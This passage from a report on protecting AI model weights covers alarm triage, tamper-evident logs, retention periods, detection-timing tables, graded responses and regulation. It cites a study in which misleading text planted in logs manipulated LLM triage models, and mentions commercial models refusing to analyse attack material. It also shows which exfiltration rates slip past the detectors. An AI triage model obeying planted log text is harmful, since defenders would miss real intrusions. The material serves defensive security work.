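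*CORTEX* (2025), which describes an earlier system that splits triage among several models, also reports substantially fewer false positives than a single model produces. The estimates it cites for the share of alarms that are false range from 40 to nearly 99 percent. Results from one company may therefore be little help in predicting how many useless alarms would remain at another.

Triage models also read text that intruders have written, such as web addresses and attempted usernames. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that misleading text in synthetic logs succeeded in 26.6 percent of tests on GPT-4o-mini without defences and 11.8 percent with the best defence. A company can reduce this risk by not letting the model close serious alarms on its own, and by having people recheck a random sample of the alarms it does close.

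Commercial models may also refuse to analyse attack material, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. It ran a model locally, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs on its own systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to test their triage model on real malicious files before an incident and to keep a local model ready. The local model may not need to be large, since Tsegai and colleagues' system worked about as well with an open 9-billion-parameter model.

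### Logs that outlast the intruder

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can delete that server's logs, so the server should send each entry to another system within seconds. That system should be append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete existing ones before a set date. Its administrators should not be the people who run the inference servers, and the two groups should have separate credentials.

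Software can make tampering visible by adding to each log entry a checksum of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the next entry's checksum no longer matches, unless they also recompute every later checksum. The company can detect that too if it regularly copies the latest checksum to a place the log's administrators can't reach.

None of this stops an intruder from switching off logging or sending false entries. Numbering the entries reveals gaps, and if a server normally sends a short status message every minute, five minutes without one should trigger an alarm. False entries are harder to detect, so defenders have to compare the log with records made elsewhere, such as the storage log or a count of bytes on the network.

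The company also has to keep its logs for longer than the slowest theft it wants to stop. If a thief needs 400 days to copy a model and the company deletes logs after 90, investigators may never learn how the thief got in. A reasonable retention period is the length of the longest theft that would still yield a valuable model, plus the time needed for an investigation. For a model that stays valuable for two years, that might mean 27 months. The company should keep logs of access to a signing key for at least as long as the key remains valid, or investigators may be unable to trace its theft, as happened to Microsoft with Storm-0558.

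Official guidance rarely specifies how long to keep logs. M-21-31, a 2021 memorandum from the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to keep most logs in searchable storage for 12 months and in an archive for another 18. The 30-month total would cover the 400-day theft, but the memorandum doesn't bind AI companies. NIST's general catalogue of controls lets each organisation choose its own period. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends a dedicated store for AI security logs with "appropriate retention and access controls".

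### The timing condition

To stop a theft, the company has to detect it and respond before the thief has a useful copy. If the thief takes r gigabytes a day and needs S gigabytes in total, the condition is:

detection delay at rate r + response time < S / r

The condition must hold at every rate the thief can choose, because a thief who knows the system will choose a rate at which the condition fails. The table applies the condition to the server from the earlier volume example, which normally sends 100 GB a day. The thief wants a copy of 100 GB, a tenth of the full model. The company runs both the threshold alarm and the CUSUM test and takes a day to respond. The table shows the average delay for whichever detector is faster at each rate.

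| Stolen per day | Time to take 100 GB | Average delay plus one day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB | 200 days | 265 days | Thief finishes |
| 1.25 GB | 80 days | 85 days | Thief finishes |
| 2.5 GB | 40 days | 30 days | Stopped at about 74 GB |
| 5 GB | 20 days | 12 days | Stopped at about 62 GB |
| 15 GB | 6.7 days | 3 days | Stopped at about 45 GB |
| 100 GB | 1 day | 2 days | Thief finishes |

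The thief succeeds by copying data either very slowly or very fast. Better detection helps against the slow thefts. If the company uses the gateway log to predict traffic and cuts the unexplained variation from 5 GB to 1 GB a day, the average time to detect a theft of 0.5 GB a day drops from 264 days to 29.

If the thief takes 100 GB a day, a better statistical test can't help, because the alarm already fires at the end of the first day. The company could check traffic every hour and cut off the server automatically, or limit outbound data. A cap of 120 GB a day on this server would leave the thief about 20 GB a day, so the theft would take five days, and the company would detect and stop it in a little over two.

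These are average delays, and the actual delay is often longer, so it would be safer to use the delay that only one theft in twenty exceeds.

Response time includes the hours before anyone reads the alarm. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents on 19 July 2026, a Sunday. If an alarm goes off on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, that adds about two and a half days to the response time, which is longer than many of the fast thefts described earlier took.

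### What to do at each level of confidence

Responders don't need to be sure of an intrusion before acting, because some actions cost very little. A company might match its actions to the strength of the evidence like this:

| Chance that the alarm is real | Action | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Replay more of the server's answers and keep its logs longer | A little computing and storage |
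| 1 in 10 | Have an analyst investigate, and replace the account's credentials | A few hours of work and a short interruption |
| 1 in 2 | Move customers to other servers and isolate the suspected one | The capacity of one server |
| Nearly certain | Cut the site's outbound link and revoke all its keys | An outage for many customers |

Sampling a suspicious server's answers more closely is the most useful of the low-effort actions. In the earlier replay example, each server sent 50,000 answers a day and the company checked about 10 of them. If the company checked 10 percent of one suspicious server's answers, or 5,000 a day, an attack that takes 14 checked answers to detect would trigger an alarm in about four minutes instead of a day and a half. The intruder has no obvious way to notice the extra checks, whereas replacing credentials would alert them.

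A cost comparison can help decide when to take drastic actions such as cutting the link. Suppose an hour's outage costs $1 million and the model at risk cost $78 million to train, the estimate for GPT-4 that RAND cited. The outage is worth it if the chance that it prevents a theft exceeds 1 in 78, or about 1.3 percent. That threshold is low, but the calculation leaves out the damage from repeated false alarms. After a third needless outage, managers would probably tell the team to stop cutting the link.

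Automatic responses are fastest and suit actions that are easy to reverse, such as slowing a server's outbound traffic. The company may prefer to have two people approve disconnecting a whole site, partly because an attacker could otherwise cause outages by deliberately triggering alarms. Responders should isolate a suspected server but leave it running, since switching it off would erase the evidence in its memory.

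### Testing with harmless campaigns

A company can measure its detection and response by staging harmless thefts. It creates a file of random data the size of a model, moves it out at several rates to a machine it controls, and records when the alarm fires and when somebody acts. The tests should start on random dates, without the analysts' knowledge. A few trusted people keep a sealed list of the tests, so that nobody can dismiss a real theft as one.

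The company can then plot one curve for each rate, showing the share of tests it had stopped by each day. If it had stopped 80 percent of the tests at 2.5 GB a day by day 40, a real thief who needs 40 days at that rate would have about a 20 percent chance of success. The false-alarm rate for the same months belongs beside the curves, because a team can make the curves look better by lowering every threshold, which also causes more false alarms.

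A few successful tests don't show that a company can reliably stop thefts. If it runs 20 tests at one rate and stops them all, its true success rate could still be as low as about 86 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Slow tests also take a long time, so the company would have to run many 200-day tests at once on different servers. It could instead add simulated thefts to a copy of last year's logs, which takes hours but doesn't test whether people respond. After every live test, it has to remove the test traffic from the baseline, or the detectors will stop flagging similar thefts.

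The accounts of monitoring by Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier include no such curves, and it is unclear whether any other developer has published them.

### What standards and laws require

The most relevant standard, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, includes little on monitoring so far. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It has no chapter on audit logs or incident response, and is meant to build on existing government standards for most other controls. Its control on exfiltration (SC-7(10)) calls for tests of whether data can leave, but doesn't specify how often to run them or what counts as a pass. The draft also calls for tamper-evident logging of the checks on AI chips. It gives response times only for burglar alarms, 5 or 15 minutes depending on how the site stores its secrets, and none for alarms about the weights.

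For detection and response, the draft refers to NIST's general controls. According to myctrl.tools' *SI-04 System Monitoring*, the monitoring control, SI-4, requires an organisation to look for attacks and unauthorised connections, analyse anomalies and adjust its monitoring when the risk changes. Each organisation sets its own objectives and methods. The same control appears in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity*, part of the rules for cloud services sold to the US government.

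NIST is also writing versions of its controls, called overlays, for AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated in October 2026, lists five planned uses, including one for AI developers, and gives model weights as an example of what the overlays will cover. The page has a 2025 concept paper and a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, but no public draft, which NIST had aimed to publish early in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The overlays will be voluntary, and organisations can adopt all or only some of the suggestions.

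Binding rules are broader and less technical. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the infrastructure they run on. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights. From January 2027, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Airia, a software vendor. None of these duties, as described, sets a maximum detection delay or a minimum detection rate. The 72-hour deadline also doesn't help with an intrusion the company hasn't noticed, though an auditor could ask to see the results of staged thefts.
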